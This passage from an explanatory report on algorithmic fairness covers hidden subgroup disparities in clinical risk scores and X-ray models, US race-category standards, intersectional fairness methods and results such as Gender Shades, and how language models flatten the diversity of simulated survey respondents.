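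A second problem is that estimates for small groups are noisy, which can exaggerate the variation between them. The study included only 779 visits by Cuban patients, for example. To check for this, Movva and colleagues randomly cut the coarse groups to about 15% of their size, to match the average granular group, and repeated the comparison. Variation within coarse groups was still larger for the same 9 combinations of outcome and measure.

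Missing labels are harder to deal with. The records gave only a coarse category for 92% of visits by White patients, 83% by Black patients, 39% by Asian patients and 9% by Hispanic patients. Some of these patients may not identify with a narrower group, while others may not have found theirs on the form or known that they could report it. Having a granular label was not clearly related to insurance, year of visit or means of arrival. Even so, the study reveals little about differences among most White patients, whose records gave only the coarse category. Some of its granular labels, such as "African" and "Southeast Asian", are also very broad.

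All the data come from one hospital, so the results for a particular group may not apply elsewhere. Brazilian patients in Boston could differ from those in Florida in age, occupation or insurance. The general finding that coarse categories hide differences is more likely to hold elsewhere, but researchers would have to test it with data from other hospitals.

### How much the errors change treatment

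An inaccurate risk score matters most if it changes how doctors treat a patient. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, estimated how often this happens when a model leaves out race. They used recommended risk models for cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer, all of which include race, and assumed these models were correct. They averaged each person's estimate over the racial groups to get one that did not depend on race.

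These estimates were too low for Black people's risk of cardiovascular disease and lung cancer, and too high for Asian people's risk of breast and lung cancer. But 98% of people would receive the same recommendation either way for cardiovascular disease, 97% for breast cancer and 95% for lung cancer. Recommendations change only for people whose risk is close to the threshold for treatment or screening.

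Those people also have little to gain or lose. Coots and colleagues set the benefit of treating someone who has the disease at 1, and the cost of treating anyone at c. The expected gain from treating a person with risk r is then

r × (1 − c) + (1 − r) × (−c) = r − c

Doctors should therefore treat people whose risk is above c. For statins, which lower cholesterol, this threshold is a 7.5% risk of cardiovascular disease. If a model puts a patient's risk at 7% when it is really 8%, the patient misses a treatment with an expected gain of only 0.005, the difference between the true risk and the threshold. Including race in the model added at most 17 units of benefit per 10,000 people in any racial group.

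The errors matter more when treatment is scarce. If only people with a cardiovascular risk above 12% could receive statins, many people just below the cut-off would miss out on a large benefit. A model that used race would then add about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients, compared with about 533 from the model that ignored race. Hospital and intensive-care beds are limited too, so errors in emergency scores may be closer to this case. Coots and colleagues considered only broad racial groups, and the errors for some granular groups could be larger.

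### Subgroups that no record names

The Boston researchers could find the Brazilian gap because the hospital had a label for Brazilian patients. They could not have found a gap this way in a latent subgroup, which has no label. Medical imaging researchers call this problem "hidden stratification", as in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020).

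An algorithm can search for groups of similar cases on which a model does badly, including groups that no expert suspects. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested this approach on 223,228 chest X-rays. They trained a neural network to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. It had an accuracy of 0.87 but a sensitivity of only 0.47, meaning that it detected 47% of the enlarged hearts.

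The search used a clustering algorithm to sort the images into 15 groups based on the network's prediction for each image and a numerical description of the image from CLIP, a general-purpose model that learned to match pictures with text. The algorithm did not use the correct diagnoses. Searching many possible subgroups can turn up gaps by chance, so Bissoto and colleagues defined the groups on one set of images, measured performance on another, and corrected for the number of comparisons.

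The table compares the lowest and highest results among groups defined by sex, age or race with those among the discovered groups. The last column leaves out one discovered group, A5.

| | Sex, age and race groups | All 15 discovered groups | Without A5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.83–0.91 | 0.61–0.92 | 0.76–0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 0.43–0.60 | 0.10–0.98 | 0.10–0.77 |
| AUC | 0.83–0.88 | 0.67–0.89 | 0.77–0.89 |

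A5's only known distinguishing feature was that the network gave its images high scores. The network classified nearly all of them as positive, so it correctly identified 98% of the enlarged hearts but only 2% of the normal ones. A method that sorts images partly by the network's predictions will tend to produce groups like this, even if the patients have nothing else in common. High scores also helped to define the two discovered groups with the next lowest accuracy. A5 was the only group whose AUC differed significantly from that of the remaining images.

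Other discovered groups are easier to interpret. In one group with more men and more people with a high body mass index, the network detected only about 10% of enlarged hearts, although its accuracy was 89%. Most people in the group had normal hearts, so the missed cases barely affected the accuracy. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that doctors should review such patients' X-rays rather than rely on the network.

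No list of the true hidden groups exists, so the researchers tested the method indirectly:

- They compared the discovered groups with recorded details of the patients and images. Many groups matched a recognisable characteristic, but some had no known explanation. Two groups had similar recorded characteristics, yet their sensitivity differed by 24 percentage points.
- They added artificial marks to the X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, so that the network would learn to rely on them. The method correctly separated all four combinations of the two marks. An analysis of one mark alone missed much larger gaps that the other caused. The marks were conspicuous by design, so real subgroups may be harder to find.
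- They retrained the network to do better on a discovered group that included many patients with pacemakers. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on enlarged and normal hearts) on 200 X-rays checked for pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. With so few images, the gain could be due to chance.

The groups were most strongly associated with how technicians had taken the X-ray, such as from the front or the side. Sex was only mildly associated with five of the groups. "Pacific Islander" was the only racial or ethnic category with a significant association, and only with one group. For this network, then, even a detailed breakdown by race would have missed most of the largest gaps.

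The groups also depend on the tool. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images and text, they found gaps about as large but different groups. Four of the 15 groups were now associated with lung disease, compared with none before. This fits Bi and colleagues' warning against treating such groups as natural types.

### What official categories make visible

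Developers of medical AI often disclose little about how their products perform in different groups. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review that found fewer than 4% of AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration came with information on race or ethnicity. Movva and colleagues note that researchers who do compare racial groups mostly use the Census categories.

Those categories follow Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, a federal standard set by the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Revisions to the standard can make a group visible in the data or hide it. For example, *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data* (1997) split "Asian or Pacific Islander" into two categories. Without that split, the X-ray study might have had no "Pacific Islander" label to compare with its discovered groups.

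The Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) replaced the 1997 standard. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists four main changes: federal forms will ask about race and ethnicity in one question instead of two, add a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin, collect detailed categories by default, and update some terms. Collecting detailed categories matters most for granular groups, because agencies would normally have to record more than a broad label.

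The new Middle Eastern or North African category would separately identify people whom the Census Bureau now counts as White, such as those who report Lebanese, Iranian or Egyptian origins. The size of this group is uncertain. Meguerditchian (2026), in *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, estimates it at 3.1 million in 2024 based on ancestry alone, and at 5.2 million when birthplace, language and other factors are included. None of the 26 groups in the Boston study is Middle Eastern or North African, so the study could not show whether the risk scores work for these patients. People who don't consider themselves White may also lack an alternative. The Office of Management and Budget allows a "Some Other Race" option only where a law requires it, which is the case only for the ten-yearly census and the American Community Survey, a large annual survey.

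The 2024 standard was still in effect in late 2026, but its adoption had slowed. In September 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (2025) gave agencies six more months to submit their plans and six more months to comply, which moved the final compliance deadline from March 28 to September 28, 2029. In March 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (2026) extended the deadline for the plans by another year, to March 28, 2027, but left the compliance deadline unchanged. Federal surveys still had no Middle Eastern or North African category in November 2026, when Meguerditchian wrote that nobody knew when, or whether, the changes would happen.

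The decennial census may move in the opposite direction. The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), a rule proposed in September, would restrict demographic questions on the grounds that the count should be "colorblind". Contreras (2026) reported in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* that race questions could disappear from the 2030 census. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) that removing them would leave health officials with less information. The public had submitted nearly 150,000 comments on the proposal by mid-November, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). NPR expected legal challenges in *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026).

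Hospitals could still ask patients about their race if the census did not, but researchers also need population figures to correct unrepresentative samples. Coots and colleagues used data from a lung-cancer trial in which about 90% of participants were non-Hispanic White, so they reweighted the data to match the age, gender and race of Americans between 40 and 80. Without race questions in the census, such corrections would depend more on sources like the American Community Survey. That survey may also publish less detail on race and ethnicity because the government has newly restricted how the Census Bureau protects privacy, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026).

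## How a model can pass a fairness test for each group and fail people inside it

A developer who has recorded everyone's race and gender may still test a model on only one category at a time. The model can treat all races equally on average, and all genders equally on average, while rejecting everyone of a particular race and gender.

### Two passed tests and a rejected subgroup

Suppose a lender receives 25 applications each from Black men, Black women, White men and White women. It approves all the Black men and all the White women, and rejects everyone else.

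| | Men | Women | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 50% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The lender meets demographic parity for race and for gender, but no Black woman gets a loan. If half the applicants in each combination of race and gender would repay, the lender also meets equalised odds for race and for gender. Within each race and each gender, it refuses half of the applicants who would repay and approves half of those who would default.

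Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) gave this example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Politicians gerrymander when they draw electoral districts to favour their own party.

With four equal cells, a rule that passes both tests must approve White men and Black women at the same rate, so Black women cannot be the only ones who lose. This changes when the minority is small. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 applicants are Black.

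| | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| Black women | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| White men | 450 | 200 | 44% |
| White women | 450 | 250 | 56% |

The approval rate is again 50% for each race and each gender. The lender still rejects every Black woman, but the rates for White men and White women now differ by only 11 percentage points. A small subgroup can therefore do very badly with little visible effect on the larger subgroups.

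### Choosing the wrong members of a group

The people a model treats unfairly may have no recorded category in common. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) argued in *Fairness Through Awareness* that an organisation can meet demographic parity by selecting the right number of people from a group, even if it selects the wrong individuals.

This can happen by mistake. Suppose that in a minority's culture, the most talented students study engineering and the less talented study finance, while the reverse is true for everyone else. An employer who doesn't know this looks for talent among finance students. It meets a quota by hiring equal shares of both groups, but the minority students it hires are the less talented ones. As in the example of unique names, the relationship between the feature and the outcome is reversed for the minority, and the quota doesn't correct this.

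An employer could also cause this failure deliberately, by interviewing weak minority candidates and later citing their poor performance as a reason not to hire from the minority. Dwork and colleagues mention reports of a milder version, in which firms made sure to interview enough minority candidates but took less care to invite the best ones.

Their alternative is to treat similar people similarly. It requires a measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, of how far apart any two people are for the task at hand. Two people's chances of an outcome may not differ by more than this distance. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, for example, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points. An employer who interviews strong majority candidates would then have to interview equally strong minority candidates.

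Deciding who is similar is difficult. Dwork and colleagues call the availability of a similarity measure one of the most challenging aspects of their approach. An employer who measured similarity by field of study would repeat the mistake in the finance example.

### Fairness for many subgroups at once

Kearns and colleagues proposed a compromise between testing a few broad groups and comparing every pair of individuals. A developer chooses a large collection of subgroups, such as all combinations of race, gender, age and disability, and requires that for each one

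size × gap ≤ γ

For demographic parity, the size is the subgroup's share of the population, and the gap is the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate. The limit γ is how much unfairness the developer will tolerate. The score for Black women, which is the size times the gap, is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 in the first lending example and 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 in the second. Kearns and colleagues define a similar test for false positive rates, in which the size counts only people without the outcome. Multicalibration applies the same idea to risk scores by requiring calibration in many subgroups.

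Multiplying by size prevents a developer from reacting to chance differences in tiny subgroups, but it weakens protection for small minorities. A limit of 0.025 would allow the second lender to reject every Black woman. With a limit of 0.01, a subgroup that makes up 1% of the population has no protection.

The collection also can't include every possible subgroup. Any imperfect model has a 100% error rate among the people it misclassifies, so it would fail a test that counted them as a subgroup. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only subgroups that a fairly simple rule can define from protected attributes, such as race or gender. Subgroups that these attributes don't reveal remain unprotected.

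### Why the search is hard

Twenty yes-or-no attributes divide people into more than a million subgroups. Estimating all the scores takes a manageable amount of data, because the amount needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes rather than the number of subgroups. Finding the subgroup with the worst score without checking each one is harder.

Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is equivalent to the known learning problem of predicting a model's decisions from people's protected attributes. If a lender approves some subgroup unusually often, knowing who belongs to it helps predict the lender's decisions. Conversely, if a simple rule predicts the decisions better than guessing, the lender must treat the people the rule picks out differently from others.

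Earlier research had shown that this learning problem is intractable in the worst case, even for rules as simple as "Black and female and over 60". So under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can solve the auditing problem in polynomial time on every dataset. The worst case may be unlike real data, as with the results on learning two rules at once. Ordinary learning methods often work well in practice, and an auditor can use them to search for unfair subgroups, though one may still exist if the search finds nothing.

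### The learner and the auditor

To train a model that meets the definition, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two algorithms, the Learner and the Auditor. The Learner tries to minimise, and the Auditor to maximise, the quantity

error + Σ penalty × (size × gap − γ)

where the sum runs over the subgroups. The version they tested works as follows:

1. The Learner starts with some model.
2. The Auditor searches for the subgroup with the highest score, averaging over all the models so far.
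3. If the score is above γ, the Auditor puts a fixed penalty on that subgroup. Otherwise it adds no penalty.
4. The Learner finds a new model that minimises the error plus the average of the penalties so far.
5. The two repeat these steps, usually thousands of times.

The result is a collection of models, and the decision-maker picks one at random for each case. Choosing at random can satisfy the definition even when no single model in the collection does. For example, the first lender could use its original rule half the time and the opposite rule the other half. Applicants in every cell would then have a 50% chance of approval. But the decisions would be no better than tossing a coin, and two identical applicants could get different decisions.

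Kearns and colleagues tested the method on data about 1,994 American communities. The model used 122 features to predict whether a community was among the 30% with the most violent crime. The Auditor could define subgroups by any weighted combination of 18 features related to race, such as the racial make-up of the population and the police force. They aimed to equalise false positive rates, so that the model would not wrongly label some kinds of community as high-crime more often than others.

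Most runs had settled after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. At one extreme, the method produced a model with an error rate of about 12% and a worst subgroup score of 0.025. A score this high could mean, for example, that low-crime communities in the subgroup made up a quarter of all communities and their false positive rate differed from the average by 10 percentage points. At the other extreme, the Auditor found no unfairness, but the error rate was about 21%. Predicting low crime everywhere would have given an error rate of 30%. Other models fell between these extremes, with different compromises between error and unfairness.

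The experiment shows that the method can work on real data and that removing the measured unfairness can have serious drawbacks. But the researchers trained and tested the models on the same records, which describe communities rather than individual people. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 follow-up study found that common fairness methods often passed tests on single attributes but left substantial violations in overlapping subgroups.

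### Gender Shades

The best-known measurements of errors in overlapping subgroups come from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled faces as male or female. The researchers collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale, which they divided into lighter and darker halves. The table shows error rates from April and May 2017.

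| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker skin | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |

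Unlike the lender in the four-cell example, these products would have failed a test on gender alone or skin type alone. But both tests would have greatly understated the problem for darker-skinned women. The skin-type test would also have been misleading about darker-skinned men, because Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% for darker skin overall but classified darker-skinned men slightly more accurately than lighter-skinned men.

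The errors for darker-skinned women are also larger than the separate effects of gender and skin type would suggest. Among lighter-skinned people, IBM's error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for women than for men. Among men, it was 11.7 points higher for those with darker skin. Adding both differences to the 0.3% rate for lighter-skinned men gives 18.8%, but the actual rate for darker-skinned women was 34.7%. The same calculation gives 7.7% for Microsoft and 5.9% for Face++, compared with actual rates of 20.8% and 34.5%.

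The make-up of a test set can hide such errors. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark for face recognition, 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. If Microsoft's product kept its error rate for each subgroup on IJB-A, its overall error rate would be about 2.2% rather than 6.3%.

Photographs from the European parliaments tended to be sharper and more uniform than those from the African ones, which could have exaggerated the gaps. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis for South Africa alone, where the photographs were good and skin types varied. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. Microsoft's product made no errors on anyone else. Only 91 of the 437 South Africans had lighter skin, so the rates for lighter-skinned people are less certain.

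Skin colour may not be the direct cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that it may correlate with facial shapes or gender presentations that were rare in the training data. The companies had not described that data, so the researchers could not check. The results cover products sold in 2017, so they are not evidence about the accuracy of current ones.

### Unfairness between groups and within them

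Breaking results down further reveals more differences between groups, but some inequality always remains among the people inside each one. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, measure both with a formula that economists use for income inequality. They first give each person a benefit:

benefit = decision − deserved decision + 1

A favourable decision counts as 1 and an unfavourable one as 0. A deserving person whom the model rejects therefore has a benefit of 0, anyone whom it classifies correctly has 1, and an undeserving person whom it accepts has 2. If n people have benefits bᵢ with mean μ, then

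total unfairness = (1/2n) × Σ [(bᵢ/μ)² − 1]

This is half the variance of the benefits divided by the square of their mean, so it is zero when everyone benefits equally. It splits exactly into a between-group part and a within-group part. To get the between-group part, an analyst replaces each person's benefit with their group's average and applies the same formula. The within-group part is the remainder.

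Speicher and colleagues illustrate the measure by applying two models to ten people in three groups. The table lists each person's benefit and the resulting unfairness.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1, 1 | 1, 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.025 | 0.175 | 0.2 |
| Second model | 0, 2 | 2, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 2, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

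The second model has no between-group unfairness, because the average benefit in every group is 1. But in group 1 it rejects the only deserving person and accepts the only undeserving one. Dwork and colleagues described this problem, which makes the second model less fair overall.

Speicher and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Suppose that, of all the models that reach a required accuracy, one has the lowest total unfairness. If a developer minimises only the between-group part and gets a lower value than that model has, the within-group part must be higher by more than the between-group part is lower. Otherwise that model would not have the lowest total. The proof compares the developer's new model with the fairest possible one, so it does not show that the developer's old model was fairer than the new one.

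Reducing unfairness between groups can increase unfairness within one of them. Speicher and colleagues trained models on records of 5,786 criminal defendants, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected to investigate a risk score called COMPAS. They used an existing fairness method to reduce the difference between White and non-White defendants in how often the model wrongly predicted that someone would reoffend. As they tightened the limit on this difference, unfairness among White defendants rose almost continuously, and total unfairness also rose over part of the range.

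As the researchers varied the share of defendants whom a model classified as low-risk, total unfairness reached almost 0.6, but the part between groups defined by race and gender never exceeded about 0.01. Dividing people by more attributes can never reduce the between-group part, which would equal the total if every person were a separate group. *Stairway to Fairness* (2025) found a similar pattern in recommendations from language models. Differences between groups generally grew as the researchers divided users more finely, but unfairness within groups was always larger.

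The within-group part includes every ordinary prediction error, and no model can avoid all such errors when the outcome is uncertain. A large within-group part therefore does not prove that a model mistreats some subgroup.

The measure can also favour very inaccurate models. Suppose that 100 applicants have identical features and 20 of them would repay a loan. A lender who rejects them all is right about 80 of them, and the total unfairness is 0.125. Accepting them all would lower the unfairness to about 0.025, even though the lender would then be right about only 20. Speicher and colleagues acknowledge that the fairest model by their measure can be far less accurate than the best one.

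### Keeping the order of people within a group

A fairness method can also change which members of a group succeed. Suppose a college's model accepts one woman and rejects another. The college then retrains the model to accept men and women at equal rates, and the new model rejects the first woman and accepts the second. The first woman could reasonably complain, since the change was meant to help women. *Within-group fairness* (Kim, Yu and Kim, 2023) proposes a requirement to prevent such reversals.

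Kim and colleagues' "within-group fairness", unlike the within-group part of Speicher and colleagues' measure, requires that a fairness method not reverse the original model's ranking of any two people in the same group. For yes-or-no decisions, this means that some members of a group may move from rejection to acceptance, or some may move from acceptance to rejection, but not both. When the goal is demographic parity, Kim and colleagues prefer a stricter version, in which nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a favourable decision and nobody in the advantaged group gains one.

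They tested this version on census data, where a favourable decision was a prediction that someone earned more than $50,000. The original neural network gave this prediction to 8.8% of the disadvantaged group and 25.9% of the advantaged group. The table compares two retrained networks.

| | Parity only | Parity and within-group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group: gained a favourable decision | 350 | 224 |
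| Disadvantaged group: lost one | 13 | 18 |
| Advantaged group: gained one | 86 | 28 |
| Advantaged group: lost one | 945 | 1,178 |
| Favourable decisions, disadvantaged group | 15.1% | 12.6% |
| Favourable decisions, advantaged group | 17.9% | 15.3% |
| Accuracy | 83.7% | 83.9% |

The extra requirement reduced the number of people who moved in the wrong direction from 99 to 46, with no loss of accuracy. But it also reduced the number of favourable decisions for both groups, and the disadvantaged group lost about two fifths of what it had gained under parity alone.

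Reversals were far more common in the COMPAS data. With parity alone, a neural network moved about 14% of one group in the wrong direction. The extra requirement reduced this only to 12%.

Kim and colleagues assume that the original model ranks people fairly within each group. They argue that historical bias operates between groups rather than within them, but concede that the assumption needs more debate. The assumption is doubtful when a group contains subgroups for which the features mean different things. If the college's original model underrated Black women compared with White women, a correction would have to change the order among women, which would be unfair under the requirement.

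*Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) earlier defined within-group fairness by comparing people's actual probabilities of success. Under this definition, a lender may not reject someone while accepting a member of the same group who is less likely to repay. The paper found that the best decision rules for some kinds of group fairness can violate this requirement. One such kind requires accepted applicants to be equally likely to succeed in every group. In principle, the definition does not depend on the original model's ranking, but a lender can only estimate the probabilities, usually with a model.

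Using group membership explicitly can prevent reversals. If a college ranks all women by one score and all men by another, and chooses a separate cut-off for each group, it never admits someone while rejecting a higher-ranked member of the same group. However, the order within each group is still only as fair as the scores.

### What unequal results can show

A disaggregated evaluation reports a model's performance separately for each group or subgroup, as Buolamwini and Gebru did. Pfohl and colleagues argue that differences in performance are not a reliable sign of unfairness, though many developers treat any difference as one. They show that even the best possible model, trained on unlimited and representative data, will usually perform differently across subgroups if the subgroups differ in their features or in how common the outcome is.

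In the earlier example of two groups of hospital patients, every score was correct, but the model missed 30% of hospitalised patients in the first group and 56% in the second. The rate was higher in the second group because it had fewer high-risk patients. To equalise the rates, the hospital would have to treat some patients differently even though their risk was the same.

Pfohl and colleagues suggest checking whether such differences explain a gap. An analyst reweights the whole population to resemble the subgroup in some respect, then compares the model's performance on the two. In the second group, a quarter of patients are high-risk. If the analyst gives high-risk patients less weight, so that they also make up a quarter of the whole population, the model misses 56% of hospitalised patients in both, which means the difference in risk accounts for the whole gap.

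What the analyst should match depends on how the groups differ.

| Difference between the groups | What to match | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Their features differ, but people with the same features have the same risk | Features | The model does not use group membership, or is the best possible |
| The outcome is more common in one group, but produces the same features in both | Outcomes | The model does not use group membership |
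| People with the same features have different risks for some other reason | Risk scores | The model uses group membership and is the best possible for each group |

If matching on features does not remove the gap, the relationship between features and outcome may differ between the groups, which would then make a pooled model unsuitable. Pfohl and colleagues tried this matching on American census data for different racial and ethnic groups. When they predicted whether people had public health insurance, differences in features generally did not explain the gaps, and adding race and ethnicity to the model improved predictions for nearly every group. When they predicted income, differences in features explained more of the gaps, and adding race and ethnicity helped less.

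A model may still need improvement even if matching makes the gap disappear. Suppose a small minority has unusual features that the model handles badly because it saw few examples in training. When an analyst reweights the population to have the same features, the model does badly there too and the gap disappears, but a better model could still help the minority. Matching also doesn't reveal bias in who the data includes, unless the analyst knows how people were selected.

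A disaggregated evaluation can show which recorded subgroups have higher error rates, but explaining why requires further evidence. The error estimates are also less precise for smaller subgroups. The *Gender Shades* data include about 270 darker-skinned women, so Microsoft's 20.8% error rate for them has a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points either way. With 25 women, the margin would be about 16 points.

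A performance gap is easier to interpret when accurate prediction is possible for everyone. Microsoft's and IBM's products classified lighter-skinned men almost perfectly, and Face++'s did nearly as well for darker-skinned men, so a photograph usually contains enough information for the task. Real differences between populations are therefore unlikely to explain why the products misclassified a fifth to a third of darker-skinned women. The gap for Brazilian patients in Boston is harder to interpret because an emergency department cannot predict with certainty which patients will need a bed.

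## How language models make groups look more uniform than they are

A language model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, can answer questions as if it were a particular kind of person. Companies and researchers now ask models to complete surveys as "a Black woman" or "a Republican", because simulated respondents cost much less than real ones. If the simulated members of a group are more alike than the real members, a problem known as flattening, anyone who relies on the simulation will underestimate how much the real members disagree.

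### Comparing four models with 3,200 people

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared language models' answers with those of 3,200 people in the United States. The comparison covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. They ran GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B in July and August 2023.

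The researchers told each model to speak from the perspective of, for example, "an Asian person" living in America. People with that identity answered the same questions. Some questions asked what it was like to have the identity, some asked for opinions on issues such as immigration, and others asked whether a message was toxic. Everyone answered in free text, and the researchers collected 100 answers from each source for each identity. They measured diversity in four ways:

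- the share of one- and two-word phrases in an answer that appeared in fewer than 5% of the other 99
- the average distance between two answers' embeddings, which are numerical representations of their meaning
- the total variance of the embeddings
- the number of categories, out of five, that the 100 answers covered (for example, how hard each answer made life sound)

All four models gave less varied answers than people did on every question and by nearly every measure. The 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five categories. When answering as non-binary people, the models often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns, as if all non-binary people had the same experience. But one real participant used both "he" and "they" and called the matter "a bit complicated".

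The category measure could understate the variety in the models' answers, because GPT-3.5 classified them and may have used a narrower range of categories than people used for their own answers. The other three measures do not depend on this classification.

Wang and colleagues then tried raising the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. At 1, the model picks words according to the probabilities it assigns them, and above 1 it picks unlikely words more often. GPT-4's answers became more varied as the temperature rose from 1.0 to 1.4, but at 1.4 they no longer made sense and still matched the diversity of people's answers only in the number of unusual phrases.

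### What the training loss rewards

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to cross-entropy, the loss that developers minimise when they train a model to predict text. They argue that it rewards likely outputs and so discourages a wide range of answers. The formula suggests otherwise:

cross-entropy = −Σ p(answer) × log q(answer)

Here p is how often an answer occurs in the text, and q is the probability that the model gives it. Suppose 70% of a group's members write that their life is hard and 30% that it is fine. A model that matches these proportions has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives "hard" a probability of 99% has an average loss of 1.39, because it gives "fine" a probability of only 1%. The loss is lowest when q equals p, so it penalises flattening. The pooled line in the earlier section, by contrast, minimises squared error by predicting an average.

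A model can reproduce its training text perfectly and still misrepresent a group, because the text is not a survey of the group. Wang and colleagues point out that writers rarely state their identity and that text naming a group often comes from outsiders. They found that some of the models' answers resembled outsiders' imitations of a group more than its members' answers. For instance, when GPT-4 discussed immigration while writing as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. If outsiders tend to repeat the same few ideas about a group, a model that learns from their text will repeat those ideas too.

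The experiment cannot separate the effect of the loss from the effect of later training, because all four models had also been trained on example answers to requests. Wizard Vicuna Uncensored's examples contained no moralising answers, and its answers were still too uniform. So flattening does not require moralising examples, but other example answers could still cause it.

### Where the spread disappears

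Testing the same model at several stages of training gives better evidence. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) did this with Llama 3.1 70B and the Tulu 3 models built from it. Each model was given short descriptions of real respondents to the World Values Survey in twelve countries, including their age, religion and general values, and predicted their answers to six questions. The table gives the standard deviation (SD) of the models' answers as a share of the SD of people's answers, averaged over countries and questions.

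| Stage of training | Share of human SD | Exact answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only (base model) | 122% | 50.3% |
| After supervised instruction tuning | 59% | 51.2% |
| After preference training | 64% | 49.7% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 60% | 50.6% |
| Preference-trained model, further trained on survey answers | 50% | 57.9% |

The base model's answers varied too much. Most of the drop in variation came from supervised instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example requests and good answers to them. This stage normally uses the same cross-entropy loss as text prediction, so the change probably comes from the examples, which show how a helpful assistant should answer rather than the range of answers people would give.

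Ziaei recorded only each model's most likely answer for each respondent, which can reduce the spread of answers. If 70% of people with a certain profile would say yes, this method would record a yes for all of them, even with a perfect model. To check this effect, Ziaei sampled answers from the two models that had learned from survey answers through preference training. For the more accurate one, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of its answers and increased their standard deviation from 50% to 51% of the human figure. The model gave nearly all its probability to one answer for each person, so recording only the most likely answer did not cause the low spread.

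Training on survey answers made the model more accurate but further reduced the spread of its answers. Always giving the most common answer for each country and question would have been right 63.2% of the time, more often than any of the models, but with no spread. A developer who selects models by accuracy may therefore favor models that understate the differences within groups. The survey-trained model also lost more spread in some countries than in others, keeping 70–87% of the standard deviation of human answers in Western, rich and democratic countries but only 11% in Nigeria.

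*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 13 base models and their instruction-tuned versions predicted people's answers to survey questions, moral dilemmas and other tasks. Instruction tuning helped most on questions where people agreed. The benefit shrank as people's answers became more varied, and on the most divisive questions tuning made the predictions worse. Hu and colleagues estimated that tuning lowered scores by 1.7 points by making predictions less varied and raised them by 6.5 points through its other effects, on a scale where 100 is perfect. They read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the tuned models to state percentages, so the two sets of scores are not fully comparable.

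Hu and colleagues attribute the result to the direction in which each kind of training measures error. Text prediction heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to something people often write. Reinforcement learning mainly penalises a model for producing answers that are rare in the target, and only lightly penalises it for leaving out a good answer. If two answers are equally good, a model that always gives one of them has an infinite loss by the first measure and a loss of 0.69 by the second. This may explain flattening in some models, but not the large drop in the Tulu models, which happened before any reinforcement learning.

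### How pooled preferences favour the majority

Preference training can also favour one group's taste over another's. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. The reward model usually assumes that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

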